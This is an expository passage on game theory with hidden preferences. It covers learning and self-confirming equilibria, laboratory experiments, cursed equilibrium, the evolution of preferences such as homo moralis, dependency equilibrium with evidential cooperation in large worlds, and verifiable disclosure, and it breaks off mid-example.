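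Disagreement can last if the players' actions produce no evidence about it. In another example, the payoffs come from one of two tables, and each player is certain of a different one:

| | Left table: column chooses L | Left table: column chooses R | Right table: column chooses L | Right table: column chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row chooses U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

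The row player is certain that the left table is the true one and chooses U, while the column player is certain that the right table is and chooses R. Both get 0 in either table, so they cannot settle their disagreement by observing their payoffs or actions.

More feedback can also end an outcome that less feedback would sustain. Dekel and colleagues describe two players who both choose A and see only their payoffs. In one state, A pays 1 if both choose it. In the other, a player gets 1 only if the two choose differently. The first state occurs 10 percent of the time, but both players believe it occurs 90 percent of the time. Each gets 1 in 10 percent of rounds and explains this by assuming that the other always chooses B. If they could also see actions, they would learn that the other chooses A and that switching to B would pay 1 in 90 percent of rounds.

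Dekel and colleagues object to assuming that players have different priors but correctly predict each other's strategies, without giving a reason why both would be true. Players might reach such an equilibrium by reasoning instead of learning, but Dekel and colleagues consider this a weak justification, since the calculations can be hard and there may be several equilibria. They don't defend the common prior assumption, and they accept that some situations are better modelled without it.

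### Types that never change

Preferences usually last longer than one round. If types are drawn once and the same types meet in every round, the prior stops mattering. Suppose that in the contribution game both players always have a cost of 0.3 and see each other's actions. Learning can then settle only at an equilibrium of the game in which both costs are known, even though neither player ever learns the other's cost. In such an equilibrium, either one player always contributes and the other never does, or both contribute with probability 0.7. The Bayesian equilibrium for p = 0.5, in which low-cost types always contribute, can't last because each player would see the other contribute every time and would stop contributing.

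In a large population, by contrast, each person can have a permanent type and still meet random partners whose types vary, so someone who sees their partners' actions learns the right frequencies. But someone who sees only their own payoffs can no longer learn from rounds played as another type. Suppose p = 0.8, low-cost people always contribute, and high-cost people never do. A low-cost person would do better by staying out. If costs changed from round to round, everyone would learn this in rounds when their cost was high and they stayed out. With permanent costs, low-cost people never stay out, so they can go on believing that hardly anyone else contributes.

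Two people with the same type can also end up with different beliefs. One tries staying out, finds that it gives a higher payoff, and keeps doing so, while the other never tries it. Dekel and colleagues call the outcome a type-heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium when beliefs can differ both between and within permanent types.

### Fixed and changing types in the laboratory

Fudenberg and Vespa (2019), in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, tested whether people are more likely to miss an equilibrium when their types are permanent. Their game has a sender, who is Red or Blue with equal probability, and a receiver, who doesn't see the colour. The sender chooses In or Out. If the sender chooses In, the receiver's choice of a square or a triangle determines the payoffs in dollars, with the sender's first:

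| Sender's colour | Out | In, square | In, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15, 15 | 20, 20 | 16, 16 |
| Blue | 15, 15 | 18, 16 | 5, 18 |

Red senders should always choose In. Receivers should then choose the square, which makes In the better choice for Blue senders too. This is the only Nash equilibrium. But a sender who chooses Out doesn't see what the receiver would have done, so a sender who is always Blue may stay Out and never learn that In has a higher payoff.

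In the game sessions, 300 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played 120 rounds with random partners. In one treatment, the sender's colour changed at random between rounds, and in the other it was permanent. Nobody knew the other role's payoffs or the probability of each colour. From round 61, students could program their choices for the remaining rounds, which helped show whether they had finished experimenting.

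In the last 20 rounds, every Red sender chose In, and receivers chose the square more than 95 percent of the time. Blue senders chose In about 67 percent of the time when colours changed but 48 percent when colours were permanent. Fudenberg and Vespa estimate the difference at 18 percentage points (p = 0.007). Among permanently Blue senders who programmed their choices, those who settled on Out had seen a median of 1.5 receiver choices, compared with 51 for those who settled on In.

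These results support the learning explanation, but a third of Blue choices were still Out when colours changed and senders had plenty of evidence from their Red rounds. Fudenberg and Vespa checked whether these senders had failed to apply that evidence to their Blue rounds. In extra sessions, they displayed the average payoff a Blue sender would have got from In, given the receiver choices the participant had seen, but this made no difference. Risk aversion may explain some of the Out choices, since a few receivers still chose the triangle and In could bring a Blue sender only $5.

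Withholding the prior can also change which equilibrium people reach. In *Belief Formation in a Signaling Game without Common Prior* (Possajennikov, 2017), participants played 36 rounds of a game in which a sender of one of two types sends one of two messages. The game has two equilibria in which the message reveals the sender's type, with the meanings of the messages swapped between them. Some groups knew the probability of the first type (1/4, 1/2 or 3/4), and others had to learn it.

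Participants who didn't know how likely each type was started with beliefs close to 50–50. They updated in the right direction but more slowly than a simple count of their observations would imply, and their beliefs about how common the types were changed more slowly than their beliefs about which type had sent a given message. When the true probability was 1/4, they played significantly differently from the groups who knew it, because early choices based on a 50–50 belief moved play towards the other equilibrium before they had learned the true figure. When it was 1/2 or 3/4, the long-run results were similar whether or not participants knew the probability.

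### Revealing preferences in the laboratory

People who play a game only once can't learn from earlier rounds. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, tested how much hidden preferences matter in this case. They first asked 164 participants in Heidelberg to rank eight pairs of payments, one to themselves and one to another person. Each participant then played four two-player games once each, with two actions per player and payments taken from these pairs. Before playing, 80 participants saw how their opponent had ranked the game's four outcomes, while the other 84 saw only their own ranking. Nobody learned any results until the end.

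One of the games had these payments in euros:

| | Column chooses L | Column chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses U | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| Row chooses D | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

A row player who cares only about money always chooses U, and a column player who knows this should choose L, which pays 4 instead of 3. But some row players may prefer an outcome where both players get 7 to one where they get 8 and the column player gets 3. A column player who thinks the row player might choose D has a reason to choose R and try for the 7.

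Brunner and colleagues analysed the 147 decisions in which a participant needed to predict the opponent's choice and had exactly one equilibrium action, given both players' stated rankings. They estimate from a regression that participants chose the equilibrium action about 29 percent of the time when the opponent's ranking was hidden and 51 percent when they could see it. Excluding participants who had ever chosen an action that was worse for them whatever the opponent did, the estimates are about 24 and 55 percent. The difference had the same direction in all four games but was statistically significant in only one when each game was tested separately.

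The 29 percent shows that Nash equilibrium with known preferences predicts poorly when preferences are hidden. It doesn't show that Bayesian Nash equilibrium also predicts poorly, since participants who didn't know their opponent's preferences were playing a Bayesian game, whose equilibrium may prescribe a different action. Brunner and colleagues found that all their data from this treatment were consistent with a version of Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which some players choose at random. But this was a weak test. The rankings show the order of participants' preferences but not their strength, so the analysts could choose exact payoffs that made the model fit.

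Even when participants could see their opponent's ranking, they chose the equilibrium action only about half the time. About a third of all participants chose a dominated action at least once, so participants had good reason to doubt that others would follow their own stated preferences. Participants in both treatments also favoured actions that could lead to their best outcome or that ruled out their worst. Brunner and colleagues contrast their results with a three-person public-good experiment by Wolff, in which showing people one another's best replies had a much smaller effect. Finding the equilibrium in Wolff's experiment took several steps of reasoning instead of one.

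How often people appear to play an equilibrium also depends on what the analyst assumes about their preferences. In *Equilibrium play in preference games*, which uses some of the same data, Rau (2021) compared predictions based on the payments with predictions based on participants' rankings, and found significantly more equilibrium play when using the rankings. Some apparent failures of equilibrium therefore result from assuming that people care only about their own money.

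### Neglecting what actions reveal

Players can know how common each type and each action is and still misjudge which types choose which actions. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models this error. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' information. A parameter χ measures the error, from χ = 0, where the model is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, to χ = 1, where each player thinks every type chooses actions with the same average frequencies.

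For example, suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth 100 to its owner and 120 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to its owner and 20 to a buyer. At a price of 60, only owners of bad cars will sell, so a buyer who understands this values any car for sale at 20 and doesn't buy. A fully cursed buyer knows that half of owners will sell but sees no connection with quality, so he values a car for sale at the average of 70 and buys it. A buyer with cursedness χ values it at 20 + 50χ, and so buys if χ is above 0.8.

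The same mistake produces the winner's curse in auctions where the object has the same unknown value to every bidder. The winner tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, and a bidder who ignores this will pay too much. Eyster and Rabin also tested their model on data from a broad range of experiments and found that values of χ above zero fit better than Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

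Whether experience corrects the mistake depends on feedback. A buyer who checks each car after the purchase will find that every one is bad, which contradicts the cursed belief. But nothing will contradict that belief if the buyer only hears, separately, how many cars are good and how many owners sell. Miettinen (2009) shows that even a partly cursed equilibrium corresponds to a case of analogy-based expectation equilibrium, a model in which players group situations together and learn only the average behaviour in each group.

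With private values, cursedness makes no difference, since a player needs to know only how often the others take each action.

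## Preferences that evolve but cannot be observed

Learning changes what people expect of a given population. Over a longer time, the population itself can change, because people with some preferences do better than others and so have more children or imitators. Even if people never see one another's preferences, they can respond to how common each preference is, so economists analyse their behaviour with Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

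The method is called the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. It separates what people want from what makes them successful:

1. Chance pairs people up to play a game.
2. Each player acts on their own preferences, and play is in equilibrium given those preferences.
3. The actions determine each player's material payoff, or fitness, which measures reproductive success or its cultural equivalent.
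4. Preferences whose holders have higher average fitness become more common.

In the contribution game, for example, calling for help might reduce every driver's actual payoff by 0.3, while some drivers feel it as a loss of 0.8 and others enjoy it. Drivers decide whether to call based on these feelings, but the actual loss determines who prospers.

### Why it matters whether preferences show

In an example from *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022), two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y has fitness (10 − y/2)x − x². If both maximise their own fitness, each chooses an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16.

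Now a few spiteful people enter the population, who subtract half of the other person's fitness from their own when they decide what to do. When one of them meets an original resident, the results are:

| Preferences | Resident's effort | Newcomer's effort | Newcomer's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 3.87 | 4.52 | 16.02 |
| Hidden | 4 | 4.5 | 15.75 |

Residents who meet each other still get 16. Spite benefits a newcomer when it is visible, because the resident expects heavy fishing and cuts back. When it is hidden, residents respond only to the average person they might meet, who is almost certainly another resident, so they don't cut back and the spiteful newcomer fishes too much. Alger cites a general result by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that when preferences are visible, other preferences can displace fitness-maximising ones in a wide class of games.

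### A model with any degree of observation

In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published a model that covers both cases and those in between. Members of a large population are paired at random to play a symmetric game with finitely many actions. A type is any utility function over the two players' actions. Each player sees the opponent's type with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is.

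Let μ(θ) be the share of type θ in the population and b(θ) the action, possibly random, that this type takes. When p = 0, play is an equilibrium if, for every type θ present, b(θ) maximises

Σ μ(θ′) · u_θ(a, b(θ′))

over all actions a, where the sum runs over the opponent's possible types θ′. This is the interim condition for a Bayesian game whose prior is the actual make-up of the population. Values are private and types independent, so every player is best-replying to the same thing, the population's average behaviour.

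A configuration consists of a distribution of types and an equilibrium for it. It is stable if it meets two conditions:

1. All the types present have the same average fitness.
2. If a small enough share of any new type enters, no resident type ends up with lower average fitness than the newcomers, as long as the residents go on treating each other as before, or nearly so.

The second condition can't require residents to be strictly fitter than newcomers, because some newcomers behave exactly like residents and so are equally fit. The model therefore predicts which outcomes can last, but not which preferences people will have. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) takes the same view in extending the framework to players from several separate populations.

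### The prisoner's dilemma with hidden and visible types

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which a player's fitness is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

Suppose preferences are hidden and all residents cooperate, for whatever reason. A newcomer who always wants to defect gets 7 in almost every match, while residents get 5. The residents can't treat the newcomer differently because they can't tell who it is.

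The same reasoning applies to any game. If the population's average behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which payoffs are fitness, then some action does better against it than the residents do. A newcomer who always prefers that action will invade. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as Ely and Yilankaya had already found in 2001.

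Conversely, every strict equilibrium of the material game is stable. Suppose all residents defect because they prefer defecting whatever the other player does. A newcomer who cooperates gets 2 in almost every match, while residents get 3. Two newcomers who meet get 5 each, but while newcomers are rare, they meet too seldom to make up the difference.

The residents must act as selfish people would, even if they aren't selfish. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that when types are hidden and the population forms many groups, preferences for one's own material payoff are themselves stable in essentially any standard environment. Alger adds that this can fail in a small population, where even one newcomer noticeably changes whom the residents expect to meet, and therefore how they act.

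The prediction for the prisoner's dilemma reverses when players can observe each other's preferences. Suppose everyone defects, and newcomers arrive who are indifferent among all outcomes. Because they are indifferent, it is an equilibrium for them to defect against residents and cooperate with each other. Their fitness is then 3 against residents and 5 among themselves, while residents always get 3. Such newcomers can invade whenever residents fall short of the efficient outcome, defined here as the highest fitness two players can reach by using the same strategy. With full observation, stable outcomes must therefore be efficient.

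Cooperation can last if types are visible. Suppose residents are indifferent between the two actions against someone who is certain to cooperate, and prefer to defect against anyone else. They can then cooperate with each other in equilibrium. They defect against any newcomer who might defect, so that newcomer gets at most 3, while a newcomer who always cooperates gets at most 5.

### A small chance of being recognised

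Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that these conclusions mostly carry over when p is close to 0 or 1, with one exception. An inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable at p = 0 may be unstable at every p above zero. The following coordination game shows how:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 4 | 0 |
| Play B | 3 | 1 |

Everyone playing B is a strict equilibrium, though everyone would be better off playing A. Newcomers who are indifferent among all outcomes now play A if they recognise another newcomer and B otherwise. In matches with residents, both sides get 1. If each player recognises the other independently with probability p, newcomers who meet each other have an average fitness of

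4p² + (0 + 3) · p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p + 2p²

This is above 1 for every positive p. Even at p = 0.01, the newcomers do slightly better than the residents.

The exception depends on the payoffs when only one newcomer recognises the other. Here the pair then gets a total of 3, more than the 2 they would get if both played B. If instead each player got 2 when both chose A, 1 when both chose B and nothing when their choices differed, the same newcomers would each get 1 − 2p + 3p² on average, and would succeed only if p were above 2/3.

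The exception also depends on players never mistaking one type for another. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal about the opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal. In the example, a newcomer with an unreliable signal would often play A against residents and get 0 instead of 1. When newcomers are rare, almost all their opponents are residents, so they lose more from these mistakes than they gain from playing each other.

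A modeller should therefore be careful about assuming that preferences are completely hidden when people might sometimes recognise each other. The reliability of the signal matters more than the size of p.

### What happens after a new type enters

A game may have several equilibria after newcomers arrive, so the results depend on which equilibrium the modeller considers. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya assume that residents stay close to their old behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma with visible preferences, the cooperative residents could also all defect in equilibrium, and the model assumes that the newcomers' arrival doesn't make them switch to defection.

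When a few newcomers enter a population, there may be no equilibrium close to the old one. In an example of Alger's, hunters choose between a hare, which is worth 1 to them, and a stag, which is worth 4 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise. They can choose the stag with probability 0, 1/4 or 1. When everyone uses 1/4, both animals are worth 1 on average, so this is an equilibrium. If a share ε of newcomers never hunt stags, a stag is worth only 1 − ε on average, so residents would rather hunt hares than randomise. Raising their probability of hunting stags slightly, to 1/(4(1 − ε)), would restore the equilibrium, but they can't choose that probability.

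Alger and Weibull avoid this problem by assuming that the set of strategies has no such gaps. They also use a stricter test of stability, in which residents must do better than newcomers in every equilibrium after a few newcomers enter, not just in those close to the old one. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object to a more basic assumption of such models, that people always play a Nash equilibrium of their subjective preferences, which they consider an artificial restriction on the strategies people might use.

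A stable outcome may also not exist. In the contribution game with a real cost of 0.3 for everyone, if preferences are hidden, drivers must call with an average probability of 0.7, as in the symmetric equilibrium with known costs, and their fitness is 0.7. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which requires each driver to call with probability 0.85 and gives a fitness of 0.7225.

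But no population with a single type can maintain this. Residents who randomise must be indifferent between calling and not calling when the other driver calls with probability 0.85. So if a newcomer also calls with probability 0.85, it is an equilibrium for the resident to call every time. The newcomer then gets 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.745, which is more than residents get from each other.

Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma with partial observation, neither universal defection nor universal cooperation is stable when p is between 0 and 1/2. Newcomers who cooperate only when they recognise each other can disrupt universal defection, because they get 3 + 3p − p² among themselves, which is more than the 3 from mutual defection. A newcomer who always defects can disrupt universal cooperation. They get 7 from residents who don't recognise them and at least 3 from those who do, so they average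 at least 7 − 4p, which is more than the 5 from mutual cooperation when p is below 1/2. If residents respond by no longer cooperating with strangers, universal cooperation has ended anyway.

### When people tend to meet their own type

So far, we have assumed that newcomers are matched at random. But people often interact with relatives, neighbours or members of the same religion, who are more likely than strangers to share their preferences. Let r be the probability that someone of a very rare type meets another person of that type, so that r = 0 under random matching. If siblings interact and each inherits their preferences from one parent at random, r = 1/2, because there is an even chance that both inherit from the same parent.

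Alger and Weibull (2013), in the published version of *Homo Moralis*, show that hidden preferences then need not become selfish. With w(x, y) for the fitness of someone who plays x against y, the preferences that prevail are

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · w(x, y) + κ · w(x, x)

The first term is the player's own fitness. The second is what that fitness would be if the other player used the same strategy, which resembles Kant's test of whether a person could want everyone to act as they do. Alger and Weibull call a person with these preferences homo moralis, and they call κ the degree of morality. A person with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 considers only what would happen if both players acted alike.

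The stable degree of morality is κ = r. A rare newcomer who plays z in a population that plays x meets another newcomer with probability r, and so has an average fitness of

(1 − r) · w(z, x) + r · w(z, z)

Residents with κ = r already choose x to maximise this expression, so a newcomer who does anything else can at best match them. Alger's precise conditions are that strategies form a compact and convex set, preferences and fitness are continuous, and the newcomers are not willing to act as the residents would.

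In the prisoner's dilemma above, homo moralis always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if it is at least 2/3. In between, the probability of cooperating is (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 for siblings. Their fitness is then about 4.56, and rare newcomers do worse:

| Newcomer's strategy | Against residents | Against each other | Average at r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5.67 | 3 | 4.33 |
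| Always cooperate | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Selfish siblings would all defect and get 3. A newcomer who always cooperated would get 2 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 3.5, and so would invade.

Homo moralis differs from an altruist, who adds r times the other's fitness to their own. Alger shows that the two behave alike in some games, including the fishing example, but not in a stag hunt. Let a hare be worth 1, a shared stag 2, and r = 1/4. Altruists then have an equilibrium in which each hunts the stag with probability 0.4 and gets a fitness of 0.92. Newcomers who always hunt the stag get 1.1, so altruism isn't stable.

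The prediction also depends on the population's structure. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) find that when people live in groups, they act as if they had a third motive, concern for how other group members fare, in addition to self-interest and Kantian morality.

### When people choose their partners

Alger and Weibull take r as given, but people often choose whom to interact with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies stable matches, in which no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Partners can also coordinate, for example by tossing a coin to decide who takes which role.

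When preferences are visible, two types of people never have lower average fitness than any rival type, whatever their share of the population. Wang and Wu call the first type morally constrained selfish. These people get satisfaction only from their own payoff, and only when the pair's total payoff is as high as possible. The second type, parochial efficient people, care about the pair's total payoff, but only if their partner is of the same type.

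When preferences are hidden, people see only labels, which may carry some information about type. Parochial efficient preferences still do at least as well as any rival in every game, but morally constrained selfish ones can lose out. In Wang and Wu's example, efficient play requires one partner to choose x and get 4 while the other chooses y and gets 2. A morally constrained selfish person who is stuck with 2 could propose a coin toss to someone with the same label, and would expect 3 if that person had the same preferences. But suppose that only a share q of the people with this label do, and the rest might accept and then choose x whatever the coin shows. Against them, the proposer gets 2 when the coin assigns y and no satisfaction when both choose x, for an average of 1. The proposal is therefore worth

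3q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

If q is below 1/2, this is less than 2, so the proposer stays in the bad match. A parochial efficient person in the same position gets no satisfaction from a partner of another type, so the proposal, which is worth 6q to them, is better than staying for any positive q. Parochial efficient people therefore leave their bad matches and find each other.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Wu (2025) compared parochial preferences with a weaker taste for one's own type, which adds to the satisfaction from a match but isn't its only source. The weaker taste was enough when types were visible, but when types were hidden, it wasn't enough in a large class of games.

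Efficient behaviour can last when people choose their partners, even though nobody sees anyone else's preferences directly, whereas random matching would lead to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The result assumes that people can find and propose to new partners without losing any payoff. This may be roughly true of business partners, but two drivers who arrive at the same accident cannot choose their partner.

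## Agents who treat their choice as evidence or can prove their type

Bayesian Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, so once the types are given, one player's choice is not evidence about another's. Agents who reason very much alike may reject this assumption. The games so far have also assumed that players can't prove their private types, such as their cost or strength, even when they would gain by doing so. That assumption fails for agents who can open their books or source code to others.

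### A prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners

Two agents who can't observe or contact each other play a prisoner's dilemma. Each may want its payoff for a different purpose, and neither knows the other's purpose. A player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every q, so every type defects in the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, whatever the prior. Each player gets 1, but would get 3 if both cooperated.

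Suppose each agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. It expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8 if it cooperates itself and 0.2 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defecting is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses by this calculation, which weights each outcome by its probability given the action. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it uses the same probability q for both actions.

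The agent may also doubt that the other reasons this way. Suppose the other agent does so with probability r and otherwise defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.4r, and defecting has one of 1.6r + (1 − r) = 1 + 0.6r, so cooperating is better if r is above 5/9.

### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, built an equilibrium concept on this calculation. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution p over both players' actions. For every action a that has positive probability, and every alternative a′, it requires

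Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

where b is the other player's action and u the player's payoff. The same must hold for the other player. If a′ has probability zero, p(b | a′) is undefined, so Spohn takes p as the limit of distributions that give every action positive probability.

In a correlated equilibrium, the right side would have p(b | a) instead of p(b | a′). A player who receives a signal to play a and considers a′ assumes that the other player will still follow their own signal. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Bayes correlated equilibrium doesn't capture evidential reasoning either, because its correlation comes from the players' information and not from similarity in how they reason.

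The figures of 80 and 20 percent don't form a dependency equilibrium. If they apply to both players, each cooperates half the time, but players who value cooperation at 2.4 and defection at 1.6 would never defect. Certain cooperation by both is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that, if they defect, the other will cooperate with probability at most 2/3. Both actions can also have positive probability in a dependency equilibrium. For example, each action is worth 2.4 if both players cooperate with probability 0.56, both defect with probability 0.16, and each outcome in which only one cooperates has probability 0.14. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium.

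Evidential reasoning can also make players worse off. In the contribution game, suppose each driver believes that if they drive on, the other will too. Driving on is then worth 0, so both call at either cost. This is a dependency equilibrium in which each gets 0.45 on average at p = 0.5, compared with 0.6 in the symmetric Bayesian equilibrium. A driver who calls would prefer that the other didn't call, whereas a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma wants the other player to cooperate too.

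### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist can accept that the agents' choices are correlated and still say that both should defect, because defecting pays 1 more in each column of the table. Learning that the other agent is a similar reasoner who will probably cooperate raises q, but this raises the value of both actions equally, so mutual defection is still the equilibrium.

In *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus describe a version of this argument that treats a choice as an intervention. An intervention has no causes inside the model, so the players' choices can't have a common cause, and it would be magical thinking for a player to let their own choice change the probability of the other's. They reply that a player's beliefs and desires do cause the choice, and that two players' beliefs and desires may have influenced each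 other beforehand. For example, the two prisoners in the original story had a long criminal career together before the police separated them.

The reply explains how choices can be correlated when neither affects the other, but it doesn't settle whether a player should care about the correlation when choosing. Spohn wrote in 2007 that players are free to maintain their entanglement and cooperate, or to break it and defect. A causal decision theorist would ask why one player can't break the entanglement alone and get the payoff of 4.

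A modeller doesn't always need to settle this dispute, because how agents actually decide matters more than how they should. Bayesian Nash equilibrium applies even to identical twins if they decide causally, but it can give the wrong prediction for agents who decide evidentially, even when the modeller has the correct types, prior and payoffs.

### Cooperating with agents whose values are unknown

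Some philosophers give a simpler argument for cooperation. Agents in the same situation will act the same way, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Spohn considers this argument too quick, and notes that it is hard to apply when the situation isn't symmetric. Situations with hidden preferences usually aren't symmetric.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies an extreme case. The universe may be so large that it contains many civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members may reason much as we do but want different things. Those who care about what happens elsewhere could each gain if they all pursued a mixture of everyone's goals. They can't negotiate or enforce such a compromise, but an agent who compromises has evidence that similar agents do too.

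In Treutlein's model, each player is a civilisation, and its type consists of its values and its means of serving its own and other types' values. All n players share a common prior. A player's payoff is a sum of contributions from every player, so type t expects

u(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t)

where u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ contributes to one of type t, given the action that type t′ takes. A player's own action affects only the first term. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type therefore does whatever is best for its own values and ignores everyone else.

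For example, suppose there are two equally likely types, drawn independently. Players who cooperate give 2 to every player, including themselves, while players who act selfishly give 3 to each player of their own type and nothing to the other type. Treutlein assumes that players of the same type always act alike. With two players, each gets 4 if everyone cooperates and 4.5 on average if everyone is selfish, because half the time the other player has the same type and there is nothing to trade. With ten other players, each gets 22 from universal cooperation and 18 on average from universal selfishness. Cooperation gives more than selfishness when there are at least four players in all.

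### Which compromise?

Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to Bayesian games. If a profile of pure strategies gives every type at least as high an expected payoff as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the players believe that with probability close to 1 everyone follows the profile, and that otherwise everyone plays the Bayesian equilibrium. A player who departs from the profile then has evidence that the others are playing the Bayesian equilibrium, so departing brings at most the equilibrium payoff. A dependency equilibrium is a limit of a sequence of distributions, and if the players' actions are independent given their types in every distribution in the sequence, it is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

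Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, and they usually leave far too many equilibria. Treutlein therefore treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem, although nobody actually bargains. He suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

Π (x_t − d_t)^p(t)

where x_t is type t's expected payoff, d_t its payoff without a compromise, and p(t) its prior probability. If d_t is the payoff in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the solution is a dependency equilibrium. Simply adding up everyone's payoffs on a common scale can leave some types worse off than with no compromise. The bargaining solution has its own difficulty, since a subgroup may do better by compromising only among themselves. In some games this is true of every outcome that leaves nobody worse off than in the Bayesian equilibrium.

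The gains also depend on how likely the types consider each other. Take two types with equal prior probability in a very large population, where each type gives another player probability b of having the other type. Treutlein's formulas give these gains over the Bayesian equilibrium:

| Probability b of the other type | Gain if payoffs grow with the square root of resources | Gain if payoffs grow with the logarithm of resources |
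|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes a billion units of resources. In the square-root case, as b shrinks, the gain falls roughly in proportion to b², because players of the other type are rarer and each gives less. With logarithmic payoffs, the first units given to the other type are worth so much that trade remains attractive even when b is small. If each type is certain that everyone shares its values, no trade is possible.

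### Who reasons like whom

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation required r to be above 5/9. In a very large population, a low r needn't prevent cooperation, because one player's sacrifice is tiny compared with what many similar reasoners provide. Treutlein shows that cooperation then depends on how values are distributed among the agents who reason alike. If two value systems are equally common overall, but 90 percent of the agents whose choices correlate with yours share your values, the relevant b is 0.1 rather than 0.5.

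DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, considers this kind of skew plausible. He sketches a model in which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, and he doubts that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should guide humans or early AIs. The LessWrong post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* goes further, arguing that we have no idea what the other agents value, so someone who changes priorities for their sake is more likely to be exploited than to gain from trade. It may also be unclear what counts as doing the same thing. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, tries to define "analogous actions" for agents who face very different decisions.

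Treutlein acknowledges weaknesses in the model. It assumes a common prior, and he isn't sure how much of the analysis holds without one. It also assumes that all players hold the same belief about how everyone's actions depend on one another, which he calls too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces that shared belief. Civilisations that can never observe each other also get no feedback that could correct a wrong prior.

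### Proving one's type

Keeping types private can lower payoffs even for agents who decide causally. If the two drivers in the contribution game could prove their costs, the one with the lower cost could call, with a shared coin toss to settle ties. At p = 0.5, each would get 0.7875 on average instead of 0.6. Asking drivers to state their costs wouldn't work, because a low-cost driver gets 0.775 by telling the truth and 0.925 by claiming a high cost. The plan therefore isn't incentive compatible, meaning that some type gains by lying.

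With verifiable disclosure, a player can stay silent but can't prove something false. A high-cost driver would produce the evidence, so the other driver would infer a low cost from silence. Economists call this unraveling. If the drivers follow the plan once they know both costs, neither driver needs to attach conditions to disclosing.

Unraveling can fail when proving one fact also reveals another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 offers to divide a territory worth 1, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose it wins a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak country 2 will then accept 0.2, but a strong one will accept no less than 0.6. An earlier workshop paper, *Commitment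 games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), gives the condition under which country 1 makes the low offer. With these numbers, country 1 offers 0.2 if it believes the probability of a strong army is below 2/3, and a strong country 2 then fights.

Inspectors could verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose that attacking this point gains country 1 an extra 0.05 and costs country 2 0.15, while attacking the wrong place costs country 1 0.1, so it won't attack on a guess. If country 2 is strong, the payoffs are:

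| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, so war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unconditional disclosure, then an offer of 0.6 and an attack | 0.45 | 0.45 |
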